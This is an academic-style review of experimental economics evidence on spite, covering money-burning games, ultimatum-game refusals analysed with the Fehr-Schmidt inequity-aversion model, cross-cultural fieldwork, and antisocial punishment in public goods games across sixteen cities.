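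Harm can continue for a long time once it starts. Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014) had players take turns stealing from each other in a vendetta game, and attributed the escalation to negative emotions. Only the first theft could count as unprovoked.

### When the victim cannot strike back

If people burned money only because they expected to be burned, burning would disappear when only one player could burn. It nearly did in the experiments by Simunovic and colleagues and by Abbink and de Haan, but not in others. *Destructor Game* (Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse, 2012) paired each "destructor" with a passive partner, and Jeon and Mago report that 15.5 percent of the destructors chose to destroy. They also describe an online experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) with over 400 American participants, about 11 percent of whom destroyed the income of a stranger they knew nothing about. In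 the Rennes experiment described earlier, deciders who could not be burned in return burned in 25.2 percent of cases.

Jeon and Mago see this remainder as evidence that some people take pleasure in destruction itself. They also note that some players paid to burn in nearly all the experiments that charged for it, and that the destruction did not fade with time in Abbink and Sadrieh's hidden treatment. The first point is weak because people also pay for revenge, and the second because players in the hidden treatment could still burn each other. The unilateral games are much better evidence for their view, because fear of being burned cannot explain the burning in them.

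Sample size may explain part of the disagreement between the unilateral games. If 11 percent of people would strike a defenceless partner, a group of 26 would contain at most one striker about a fifth of the time. The result of Simunovic and colleagues therefore does not rule out the rate Chowdhury and colleagues found.

The harm was also much worse in the strike games. A player willing to take part of a stranger's earnings may not be willing to wipe them out, particularly when it costs money. Chowdhury and colleagues let people destroy for free, so the 11 percent who did so may include some who were careless or curious. Players in an earlier unilateral experiment by Zizzo (2003), which Jeon and Mago also review, burned less than players who could be burned in return, and were more sensitive to the cost.

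Envy may account for some of the remainder too. In the Czech experiment, the choice about the richer, inactive partner was a unilateral game. Between 8 and 10 percent of the students burned that partner's money, close to the rate Chowdhury and colleagues found, but only five students went on to burn regardless of what their partner did. The Americans in the 11 percent group did not know their partner's income, and some may have assumed it was higher than their own.

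The burning in the Rennes experiment is harder to explain without spite. Deciders knew both incomes and had to pay to burn the other person's money. They burned most readily when they were not behind, which fits neither fear of being burned nor envy. But the pattern reversed when the experimenters presented the same outcomes as a chance to give.

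## Why do people turn down offers of money, including generous ones?

Like the deciders at Rennes, a responder who refuses an offer in the ultimatum game pays to make someone else poorer. But the responder has usually just received a low offer from that person. Refusals of low offers are more common than unprovoked money burning but weaker evidence of spite, because anger and the dislike of having less than the other person can explain most of them.

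### What responders refuse

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), Güth recalls wanting to know whether people would still divide money fairly in the simplest bargaining game he could think of. If both players care only about money, the responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest amount possible.

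Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* describes an experiment in which 21 pairs divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. One player in each pair proposed a split, and the other accepted or refused it. The average offer was 37 percent, and seven proposers offered an equal split. Responders refused about one offer in ten, including one of 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

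Two decades later, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40 percent of the sum, and responders refused 16 percent of offers. Refusal rates in individual results ranged from zero to 40 percent. Responders refused less often when they were offered a larger share and when the sum itself was larger. A later section covers very high stakes.

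Few proposers make low offers, which keeps the average refusal rate down. In the ten experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulated, 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Responders accept almost all offers near half. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20 percent, and that a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible should offer 40 or 50 percent.

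### The price of a refusal

Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, these refusals indicate how much a person dislikes being behind, which is measured by α. A responder offered a share s, smaller than half, refuses when s is below α/(1 + 2α), or equivalently when α exceeds s/(1 − 2s). Refusing a 20 percent offer therefore requires an α above 0.2/0.6, or one third. The refusal threshold stays below one half however large α becomes, so envy alone never leads anyone to refuse an equal split.

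An offer above half puts the responder ahead, so β applies instead of α. Accepting is then worth s − β(2s − 1), and the responder refuses only if β is above s/(2s − 1).

| Offer to the responder | Price of each unit taken from the proposer | Alpha needed to refuse | Beta needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.125 | Does not matter |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.33 | Does not matter |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.75 | Does not matter |
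| 40% | 0.67 | 2 | Does not matter |
| 50% | 1 | No value is enough | No value is enough |
| 60% | 1.50 | Does not matter | 3 |
| 70% | 2.33 | Does not matter | 1.75 |
| 80% | 4 | Does not matter | 1.33 |

If most people refuse an offer of 20 percent, most people must have an alpha above one third. The introduction to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, says that most do refuse offers of 20 percent or less. Fehr and Schmidt thought a few people have an alpha as high as 4. Such a person would give up a dollar to make a richer person lose $1.25, and would refuse any offer below about 44 percent.

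A spiteful responder refuses the same low offers as an inequity-averse one with the same alpha, because beta does not affect choices about offers below half. A responder who dislikes the proposer having money also refuses low offers first, because harming the proposer costs least there, as the second column of the table shows. Experimenters therefore cannot distinguish spite from a wish for equality using low offers alone, however many they collect.

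A responder who refuses an offer of 20 percent gives up 0.25 for each unit the proposer loses, close to the 0.2 that the Rennes deciders paid. Most responders refuse at this price, whereas the Rennes deciders burned money in about a quarter of cases. The comparison is rough because the Rennes figure averages over many pairs of incomes and the experiments recruited different people. But it suggests that many responders who refuse a poor offer would not have paid to harm a stranger who had done nothing to them.

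### Does it matter who made the offer?

If people refuse offers out of spite or inequity aversion, it should make no difference whether a person, a computer or a lottery chose the split.

Sally Blount (1995) found that responders accepted unequal splits more often when a computer had drawn them at random than when another participant had chosen them. This fits the idea that people refuse offers out of anger at the proposer. But a random draw also gives everyone the same chance of the larger share, so some responders may have thought the procedure was fair even when the outcome was not.

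The proposer's alternatives matter too. An offer of 2 out of 10 looks greedy from someone who could have offered 5, but not from someone whose only alternative was to offer less. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders refused identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. They concluded that no theory based only on final incomes can fully explain these refusals. This result counts against spite as much as against inequity aversion, because refusing 2 out of 10 takes 8 from the proposer whatever the alternatives were.

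Fehr and Schmidt had seen this problem. They agreed that intentions matter but left them out because including them would have made the model much harder to apply to games with many players. Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* uses anger instead. In its model, people expect a minimum of altruism from one another, and a responder becomes angry when a proposer falls short of it. The angry responder wants the proposer to lose money for its own sake, much as a spiteful person would. But the motive is retaliation, because the responder feels this way only towards someone who has shown themselves to be selfish. Rotemberg argued that his model explains the many equal splits with more plausible parameter values than Fehr and Schmidt's.

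Some people refuse unequal offers even when nobody is to blame for them. In one of the experiments in *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity*, the unequal offers were of lower quality, for instance because the coins were less desirable. Responders refused these offers more often when they came from a person than from a computer, but some refused the computer's offers as well. Anger at a proposer cannot explain those refusals. Either dislike of being behind or spite could, but the experiment cannot show which did, because both lead people to refuse offers below half.

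### Refusals that do not hurt the proposer

If responders refuse in order to make the proposer poorer, they should stop refusing when it no longer has that effect. Güth, Marchand and Rullière had one proposer offer a share of 50 French francs to several responders at once. Each responder stated in advance the lowest share they would take, and the computer chose one of those who accepted. A refusal harmed the proposer only if all the other responders refused too.

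Fehr and Schmidt describe a five-round game in which responders competed. By the last round, the lowest share responders would accept averaged under 5 percent, and 71 percent of them would have accepted an offer of zero. The average offer had fallen to 15 percent. Someone who wanted to harm the proposer or close the gap had little reason to refuse in this game, and most players stopped refusing. The experiment was small, and people may also have accepted because refusing could leave them behind another responder as well as the proposer.

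In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their share either way. For a responder with a positive α who is offered a share s, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and refusing is worth −α(1 − s). Accepting is therefore better by s(1 + α), which is positive for any offer above zero. A spiteful responder also accepts, because refusing would lose them money and widen the proposer's lead without harming the proposer.

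Yet Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found that a substantial minority of responders refused unfair offers in this game, though fewer than in the ultimatum game. Some responders refused even in a private version, in which the proposer would not learn of the refusal, so they cannot all have been sending a message. Yamagishi and colleagues suggested that anger commits people to rejecting bad treatment even when they gain nothing by it.

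Spite might explain the people who refuse only when it hurts the proposer, but inequity aversion and retaliation might explain them equally well. The other refusers gave up money without harming anyone, so they do not meet the definition of spite. Counting every refusal in an ordinary ultimatum game as an act of harm therefore overstates how many responders want to do harm. The impunity game does not show exactly how large the overstatement is, because a person who would refuse out of self-respect may also enjoy the proposer's loss in an ultimatum game.

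### Refusals in small-scale societies

Most of the responders in these experiments were students in rich countries. In 2000, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reported an ultimatum game with Machiguenga men in the Peruvian Amazon. According to Oosterbeek and colleagues, 21 proposers divided a stake of $160, and the average offer was 26 percent, less than students in Los Angeles offered. The refusal rate was 4.8 percent, or one responder.

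If every offer had been 26 percent, any responder with an alpha above 0.54 would have refused. Either almost none of these men disliked being behind that much, or they did not see a low offer from a stranger as unfair. The formula treats an equal split as the standard of fairness, which Fehr and Schmidt defended for laboratory players, who arrive as equals and get their roles by chance. In a society with different customs, people may see a proposer who keeps three quarters as merely lucky to go first.

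Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists then took the game to 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. They published the main results in 2001 and a full account in 2005. Offers were higher in societies that relied more on markets. The meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues includes this work, and the results for the countries below come from similar fieldwork.

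| Country | Number of results | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | 1 | 51% | 0% |
| Kenya | 1 | 44% | 4% |
| Papua New Guinea | 2 | 40.5% | 33.5% |
| Tanzania | 4 | 37.5% | 19.3% |
| Bolivia | 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Mongolia | 2 | 35.5% | 5% |
| Peru | 1 | 26% | 4.8% |

Average offers in Bolivia and Papua New Guinea were within four points of each other, yet the Bolivian responders accepted every offer and the Papua New Guineans refused a third of theirs. No single value of alpha fits both places. But each of these results comes from one community. The meta-analysis has a median stake of only $10, and many of its samples have only a few dozen pairs, so one or two refusals can change a sample's refusal rate by several points.

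Oosterbeek and colleagues tried to explain differences between countries with national scores for individualism, trust, respect for authority and acceptance of unequal power. None of these scores predicted refusals. Refusal rates were about 13 points higher in their Asian group than in the eastern United States, but the difference was only marginally significant, and that group combined Japan and Indonesia with Mongolia and Papua New Guinea. They also warn that an experiment in one city is weak evidence about a whole country. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse.

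### Who punishes on whose behalf?

Henrich and colleagues (2006) compared two kinds of punishment in 15 populations. In the ultimatum game, the recipient of a low offer does the punishing (second-party punishment). In the third-party punishment game, one player divides money with another who has no say, and an observer may pay to reduce the first player's income.

*Cross-Societal Variation in Norm Enforcement Systems*, a review by Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues, reports that some people in every population were willing to punish in each game, and that more did so as the split became more unequal. People in small communities were the least likely to refuse unfair offers. If people everywhere had refused out of a fixed taste for harm, community size should have made little difference.

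Frank Marlowe, who studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, read the evidence differently. He and his colleagues (2008, 2011) compared 12 societies. Molho and colleagues report that second-party punishment varied little between these societies, while third-party punishment rose with the size of the community and the ethnic group. The Hadza fit this pattern: they refused low offers in the ultimatum game but rarely paid to punish someone who had cheated a third person.

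In "The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation" (2011), Marlowe and colleagues argue that anger at being cheated is nearly universal, and that it made selfishness disadvantageous long before people began to punish on behalf of strangers. If proposers offer more because they fear refusal, refusals can sustain sharing even if nobody means to protect a norm.

"Spiteful" here has its biological sense of harming both oneself and another, and does not imply that a Hadza responder wants the proposer to be poorer for its own sake. Even in that sense, the label is doubtful outside the experiment, because a person known to refuse poor shares may get better ones later and so gain overall. Refusal is a pure loss only when the game is anonymous and played once, and villagers who rarely deal with strangers may not treat it that way.

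Evidence from outside the games further complicates Marlowe's account. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues coded 3,961 passages from ethnographies of 60 mostly nonindustrial societies. They found third-party punishment in about 94 percent of the societies and second-party punishment in about 67 percent. Their broad definition of third-party punishment included action by kin, friends and communal institutions as well as by unconnected individuals. Ethnographers may also be more likely to record a public sanction than a private act of revenge.

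Garfield and colleagues found that second-party punishment was more common in societies with less specialized labor and less political organization. Marlowe's account predicts something like this, but in the experiments, people in small communities were the least likely to refuse unfair offers. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two methods measure different things. For example, a person who takes revenge on a neighbor for theft may not be offended by a small gift of an anthropologist's money.

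### Refusing more than half

The 15-society project also found refusals that none of these motives can explain. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half, and responders refused many of these offers as well as low ones.

Inequity aversion can explain refusals of generous offers only if beta, the weight people put on being ahead of others, is extremely high. A responder who turns down 70 percent must have a beta above 1.75 (see the table of thresholds), and no larger offer brings the requirement below 1. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values of 1 or more because a person with a beta of 1 would throw away a dollar to shrink their own lead by a dollar. A person who refuses 70 cents of a dollar gives up that money to remove a lead of only 40 cents.

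Spite is also a poor explanation for refusing generous offers. A player who likes to be ahead should gladly accept a 70 percent offer, since it brings both money and a lead over the proposer. A player who only wants the proposer to have less could refuse, but would give up 2.33 units of money for every unit the proposer loses. That player would also have to refuse every smaller offer, since those refusals cost less per unit the proposer loses. Anger at unfairness cannot be the reason either, unless the responder finds the generosity itself insulting.

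Henrich and colleagues proposed that the Au and Gnau applied their gift-giving customs to the game. In many Melanesian societies, a large gift that nobody asked for creates a debt. The giver may demand repayment at an awkward time, and the recipient has lower standing until then. A responder who sees the offer this way turns down the money to avoid the obligation, and the proposer's loss is a side effect.

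This interpretation explains why people would refuse large offers in particular, and why proposers would make them, since a large gift raises the giver's standing. Its weakness is that the players were anonymous. A proposer who does not know who received the money cannot demand anything in return, so the responders must either have been following a habit that had no purpose in the game or have doubted that their choices would stay secret. An outside experimenter may not be able to convince villagers of that secrecy in a few hours.

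Some responders may have refused because they misunderstood the ultimatum game. It was unfamiliar, the instructions had to be translated, and many players had little schooling. But confused people should refuse at about the same rate whatever the offer, while people who fear an obligation should refuse more often as the offer rises above half. Telling these explanations apart requires refusal rates for each size of offer, and experiments with a few dozen pairs produce only a handful of offers of any one size.

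With the strategy method, responders say in advance whether they would accept each possible offer. Henrich and colleagues used it in the 2006 experiments, and in some populations refusals became more common again for offers above half. Most of these answers cost the responder nothing, since proposers seldom offer that much. People who answer a long series of questions may also feel that their answers ought to change at some point. In their meta-analysis of ultimatum studies, Oosterbeek and colleagues found refusal rates about 13 percentage points higher with the strategy method, so it may encourage refusals in general. The Au and Gnau results from the first project are more convincing, because those responders turned down offers that proposers had really made.

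Other experimenters could easily have missed refusals of generous offers. All the strategy-method studies in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues asked responders only for the lowest share they would accept, so responders could not refuse a larger one. Güth and Kocher report that when experimenters did allow such refusals, a small number of responders consistently refused offers above half, so the behavior is not unique to Melanesia. Few proposers elsewhere offer more than half, and nobody knows how often responders there would refuse.

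## Why are cooperators punished, and why more in some societies than in others?

The Au and Gnau responders gave up money by refusing generous offers from strangers. Similarly, some players in public goods games pay to take money from people whose contributions have just benefited them. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues saw this in 1992, but few researchers studied it until Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) that students in some cities punished cooperators as harshly as they punished free riders.

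### One round of the game

Herrmann and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students played anonymously at computers in groups of four. In each round, each player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common fund, which returned 0.4 tokens to every member for each token contributed. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens.

Players then saw what the others had contributed and could buy up to ten deduction points against each of them. A point cost the buyer one token and the target three. Nobody learned who had bought points against them. The groups stayed together for ten rounds. The same students had already played ten rounds without the option to punish.

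Suppose A contributes 20 tokens, B 15, C 10 and D 5. The fund then holds 50 tokens and pays 20 to each player.

| Player | Contribution | Earnings before punishment | If D spends 3 on A | If A spends 3 on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| B | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 5 | 35 | 32 | 26 |

When D spends 3 tokens to punish A, A loses 9, so D's lead grows from 15 to 21. If A punishes D instead, the lead shrinks from 15 to 9. In both cases the punisher is 3 tokens poorer but gains 6 relative to the other player.

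D gains this standing only against A. D's lead over B and over C shrinks by 3 tokens, so D's lead over the average of the other three stays the same. This is true of every punishment in this game, because each token the punisher spends takes three from the other three players combined, or one each on average. D doesn't move up a place either, because a player who contributes less than another always earns more in that round and is already ahead. A desire for rank can therefore explain why someone punishes a higher contributor only if the punisher cares about leading that particular person, or expects to lose tokens too and wants to stay ahead. It more easily explains why someone punishes an equal contributor, since spending one token puts the punisher two tokens ahead.

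### Sixteen cities

The table lists the cities from the most antisocial punishment to the least, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
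| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |

The cities differed only slightly in how they punished free riders but greatly in antisocial punishment. Once punishment was possible, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the tokens in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). In five cities the option to punish did not significantly change contributions, whereas earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

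To find out why punishment failed in some places, Herrmann and colleagues estimated how much below-average contributors raised their next contribution for each deduction point they received. The estimate was positive in every city but one, and significant in 11. It tended to be smaller in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.87). They suggest two reasons, which the experiment cannot separate. Low contributors have less to gain from contributing more if high contributors lose tokens too, and students in some cities may feel less ashamed when others punish them.

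Antisocial punishment and low contributions were also linked among groups in the same city, so culture can't be the whole explanation. Across 273 groups, an extra point of average antisocial punishment went with contributions 2.2 tokens lower in rounds two to ten, or 1.3 tokens lower after allowing for differences between cities. But players punished and contributed in the same rounds, so low contributions may have provoked some of the punishment as well as resulted from it.

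The cities where students later punished cooperators most also had the lowest contributions in the first round with punishment, before anyone had lost any tokens. The students must have brought some of this low cooperation with them, or learned it in the ten rounds without punishment.

### Who counts as a cooperator?

The definition of antisocial punishment includes punishing players who contributed the same amount as the punisher. If all four players in a group contribute nothing, any punishment counts as antisocial, even if the punisher is angry about free riding. The same rule applies when all four contribute everything, but those players have little reason to be angry with each other. Groups that cooperate badly could therefore score high on antisocial punishment even if nobody in them wanted to harm a cooperator.

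Fu and Putterman (2018) avoided this problem by counting punishment of anyone who had contributed more than the group's average, which they called perverse punishment. If all four members of a group contribute nothing, nobody is above average. *Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) reports that their results were similar, so the choice of definition does not explain the pattern across cities.

Andrews reanalyzed the same data and found that people who contributed more in absolute terms did not lose more tokens to punishment in any city. Each extra token contributed generally went with 0.05 to 0.10 tokens less punishment. In Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relation, so students there seem to have punished people more or less regardless of what they had contributed.

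Andrews also sorted players into those who contributed nothing, 1 to 9 tokens, 10 to 19 tokens and all 20. Players of every type punished those who gave nothing more often, and more severely, than those who gave everything. Low contributors were more willing than high contributors to punish someone who had given everything, but non-contributors who punished a cooperator did so less often than they punished each other. Riyadh and Muscat were again exceptions. In most cities, then, punishment was aimed mainly at free riders, and antisocial punishment was a smaller part of it. Athens came second for antisocial punishment, yet its students, like most others, punished higher contributors less. Average contributions there were only 5.7 tokens, so many of the "cooperators" they punished may have contributed very little.

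### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues compared punishment in each city with measures of civic norms and the rule of law in its country. The civic norms scores come from the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of adults rated how justified it is to evade tax, claim benefits fraudulently or dodge fares on public transport. A score of 10 means "never justified". The countries in the experiment scored between 6.91 and 9.79, nearly the full range of the 81 countries with data. The rule of law scores come from the World Bank and combine many indicators of how far people trust the police, the courts and the enforcement of contracts. They run from −2.5 to 2.5, and the countries in the experiment scored between −1.23 and 1.96.

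Students punished cooperators more in countries with weaker civic norms and a weaker rule of law. In a regression with both measures, each had a significant negative coefficient for the punishment of cooperators (−0.74 for civic norms and −0.62 for the rule of law). For the punishment of free riders, the coefficient was positive and significant for civic norms and close to zero for the rule of law. Cooperators may be punished less where civic norms are strong because people who think fare-dodging is wrong don't resent someone who pays their share. Where people trust the courts, they may also be less used to taking revenge.

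These results are less certain than they look. The regression on antisocial punishment used 19,850 decisions, and the tests treated each group of four students as independent. But all the groups in Minsk share a single score for Belarus, so comparing them can't show whether a different score would have changed how the students behaved. Two of the cities are Swiss, which leaves at most 15 countries to compare. With 15 observations, a simple correlation has to be larger than about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant, and that threshold assumes the countries are unrelated. Three of them were once part of the Soviet Union, and four are neighbors or near neighbors in northwestern Europe.

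Many other national characteristics also correlate with the punishment of cooperators. The review *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013) lists democracy, income per person, individualism, acceptance of unequal power and the value people place on self-expression. Since rich countries tend to be democratic, individualist and well policed, a sample this small can't show which of these matters. The students in the experiments may also differ from the adults whose answers produced the national scores.

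Sylwester and colleagues report that in Gächter and Herrmann's (2011) one-shot games in rural and urban Russia, antisocial punishment was unrelated to age or region but more common among people with a university degree and among members of voluntary organizations. If strong civic norms restrained people from punishing cooperators, members of voluntary organizations should have done it less, but Sylwester and colleagues point out that such organizations may have a different character in the former Soviet Union.

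### Revenge

People who punish free riders seem to want to return a harm. *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment* (Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026) reports a one-shot game with 320 people in Nice. Players who said they tend to return harm punished low contributors more, while a separate measure of inequality aversion did not predict punishment. Free riders may punish cooperators for the same reason. A free rider who has lost tokens doesn't know who punished them, but can guess that it was one of the high contributors and may punish high contributors in the next round.

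Herrmann and colleagues tested for revenge by checking whether players bought more punishment points against equal or higher contributors after losing tokens in the previous round. Across all the cities together they did, and the effect was highly significant. Within single cities it was highly significant in seven, weaker in two and not significant in the other seven. Revenge is therefore a likely motive in many cities, but the test is not conclusive, because in a group where everyone punishes a lot, players who lose many tokens in one round will also buy many points in the next, even if they don't want revenge.

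One-shot games rule out revenge for past punishment. Sylwester and colleagues describe one such experiment, by Gächter and Herrmann (2009), in which Russian participants still punished cooperators more than Swiss participants did. Pre-emptive retaliation can explain this, as in two-sided money burning, because low contributors may expect high contributors to be punishing them at the same time.

Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which players could strike back at whoever had just punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. Players evidently take revenge when they know who punished them, and others anticipate it. But this is retaliation, so counter-punishment is poor evidence of spite.

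### Rank and the price of harm

Sylwester and colleagues argue that people punish cooperators to gain status in the group. If they are right, the price of punishment should matter a lot. When each unit spent on punishment takes one unit from the target, the gap between punisher and target stays the same, while the punisher loses money relative to everyone else.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) varied the price of punishment in an experiment in Switzerland. According to Sylwester and colleagues, free riders often punished cooperators, and each other, when spending one unit removed several from the target. They stopped punishing cooperators when one unit removed only one, which left the gap between punisher and target unchanged. Cooperators kept punishing free riders at the higher price. This is among the best evidence that free riders punish to get further ahead, and it is why Falk and colleagues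 called such sanctions spiteful. But free riders seeking revenge might also have stopped because it had become more expensive.

Other experiments, which Sylwester and colleagues also review, conflict with it. Egas and Riedl (2008) ran repeated games with Dutch speakers around the world. Punishment of more cooperative players made up 28 percent of all punishment when it was cheap, about 20 percent when punishers paid as much as the target lost, and 13 percent when they paid three times as much. A punisher who pays 3 to remove 1 ends up worse off relative to the target. In American data analyzed by Carpenter (2007), free riders who punished cooperators did not respond to the price.

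Houser and Xiao (2010) let recipients in a dictator game, where one player divides the money, pay a fixed $1 to deduct as much as they liked from the divider. Two thirds of those who punished took more than they needed to make the payoffs equal. A wish for equality doesn't easily explain this, but anger may, because the divider had just treated them badly. Masclet and colleagues (2003) let players in a public goods game express disapproval with points that cost nobody any money. Players gave these points to free riders but not to cooperators. If people punished cooperators to change their behavior or to tell them off, they should have used the free points too, so people who punish cooperators seem to want them to lose money.

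In the newest test of these motives, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026, *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*) gave 2,010 British and American adults six one-shot games. In each game another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing. Participants said in advance whether they would pay 10 pence to reduce that player's money if the player stole, and whether they would do so if the player did nothing. The games differed in who was richer, whether a computer made the choice, who the victim was, and whether the 10 pence removed 30 pence or only 10. Each motive should produce a different pattern across the twelve decisions, which makes it possible to tell the motives apart.

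More than four in ten participants never punished anyone. Only six out of 2,010 exactly matched one of the two patterns that fit a wish to get ahead of the other player, and nobody punished only the players who had done nothing. Some participants punished harmless players in some of the games, but they did so about as often when spending 10 pence took only 10 pence from the other player. If they had only wanted to get ahead, they should have stopped, because both players lost the same amount. Some were probably careless, since people who reported choosing at random also tended to report wanting to punish those who had done no harm.

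This is evidence against rank as a general explanation, but it is weaker than it looks. One of the two competitive patterns required people to pay in ten of the twelve cases, so a moderately competitive person would not have matched it. Boston and Nottingham were also among the cities with the least antisocial punishment in 2008, and the desire for rank may be more common elsewhere.

### Resentment of do-gooders

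Some people may dislike cooperators because generous behavior makes others look bad. In an American experiment by Parks and Stone (2010), which Sylwester and colleagues describe, group members voted to expel the most selfish members and also those who gave a lot to the common fund and used little of it. The suggested reasons were that members compared themselves with the generous person and did not want to live up to that standard. Voting to expel someone is different from paying to harm them, but it is also costly, because a group that loses its best contributor loses money.

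Pleasant and Barclay (2018) linked this resentment to a material interest. People like to choose cooperative partners, so a low contributor who hopes to be chosen has a reason to undermine a generous rival. In their public goods game, antisocial punishment was more common when players were competing to be picked as partners for a later task than when there was no such task. This is strong evidence that competition for partners can cause antisocial punishment. But a player who harms a rival to win a profitable partnership is acting from self-interest rather than spite.

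The 2008 data don't fit resentment of do-gooders very well. If the most generous players caused the most resentment, they should have lost the most tokens, but in most cities the opposite happened. Herrmann and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some people punish an equal or slightly higher contributor to push them to give more. A player who contributes 8 tokens and punishes another who also contributes 8 may be complaining that 8 is too little. This motive would be selfish if the punisher didn't intend to give more as well, and even helpful if they did. Sylwester and colleagues note that in 12 of the 16 cities, players who had lost tokens in this way did not contribute less afterwards, perhaps because they assumed that they had deserved it.

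### Could it pay in the long run?

Many early evolutionary models of punishment allowed only cooperators to punish and only free riders to be punished, so antisocial punishment could not appear in them. Rand and Nowak (2011) modeled a public goods game that players could refuse to join, and allowed every type of player to punish every other. With this full set of strategies, the option to punish no longer increased cooperation, and selection favored substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions. Rand and Nowak concluded that punishment is mostly a way for individuals to protect themselves against competitors.

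The model shows that the behavior can be advantageous, but it doesn't show that people do it for the advantage. Someone who harms a rival only because they enjoy the rival's loss could still do well under these conditions. Spite, in the sense used in this report, could be the feeling that leads people to do what selection favors.

Sylwester and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why societies differ. Where people often break norms and the law is weak, someone who harms a cooperator is unlikely to suffer for it. Where hierarchy is steep and resources are scarce, a higher rank is worth more. People in such places should benefit most from punishing cooperators. The argument fits the national correlations, but it was based on them, so they can't independently test it. A proper test would have to vary how much rank is worth and measure whether people punish cooperators more when it is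 worth more.

### What players expect of each other

Cities may also differ because students expect different behavior from one another, even if their motives are similar. In Gächter and Herrmann's comparison of Russia and Switzerland, participants in both countries accurately predicted the amount of antisocial punishment. The option to punish raised contributions in Switzerland but lowered them in Russia, where the fall came mostly from the highest contributors giving less. Sylwester and colleagues suggest that these players expected to be punished for their generosity.

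An experiment in Istanbul suggests that expectations formed in the laboratory also matter. Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2023), in *The seeds of success*, suspected that playing ten rounds without punishment first had discouraged the students in the 2008 study. They used the same university and the same rules, but had 60 students play only with punishment and another 60 only without it.

| Istanbul | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Earnings without punishment | Earnings with punishment |
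|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and colleagues | 5.4 | 7.1 | 23.3 | 17.0 |
| Gürdal and colleagues | 6.1 | 10.9 | 23.6 | 19.4 |

This time punishment raised contributions significantly. The students who had not been through the discouraging rounds started at 9.1 tokens instead of 6.5, and groups that started well stayed cooperative. Players punished someone 52 percent of the time when that person had contributed less than they had, and 18 percent of the time when that person had contributed as much or more.

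Gürdal and colleagues attribute the change to the order of play, and argue that the other cities with low contributions might improve in the same way. But their experiment did not vary the order. They compared their students with students who had played about fifteen years earlier, and the city could have changed since then. Each condition also had only 15 groups. Students in Boston had played the same ten rounds without punishment first, yet they then contributed 16 tokens immediately. Even if the order matters, it is unclear why it discouraged one set of students and not the other.

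Small changes in the game also change how countries rank. Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment raised contributions in both Boston and Chengdu. But when pairs of players could cooperate, defect or punish in each round, the option to punish raised cooperation in Boston (Dreber and colleagues, 2008) and not in Beijing (Wu and colleagues, 2009), where many players punished indiscriminately. A high rate of antisocial punishment in a city is therefore weak evidence that its people are more spiteful, just as money burning was weak evidence of spite among the Czech students, who burned money mainly when they expected others to burn theirs.

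### Does punishment leave groups better off?

Higher contributions do not make a group richer if it loses too much to punishment. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, the group gains 0.6 tokens for each token contributed and loses 4 for each deduction point. Each point therefore has to raise contributions by almost seven tokens, in that round or later, for the group to break even.

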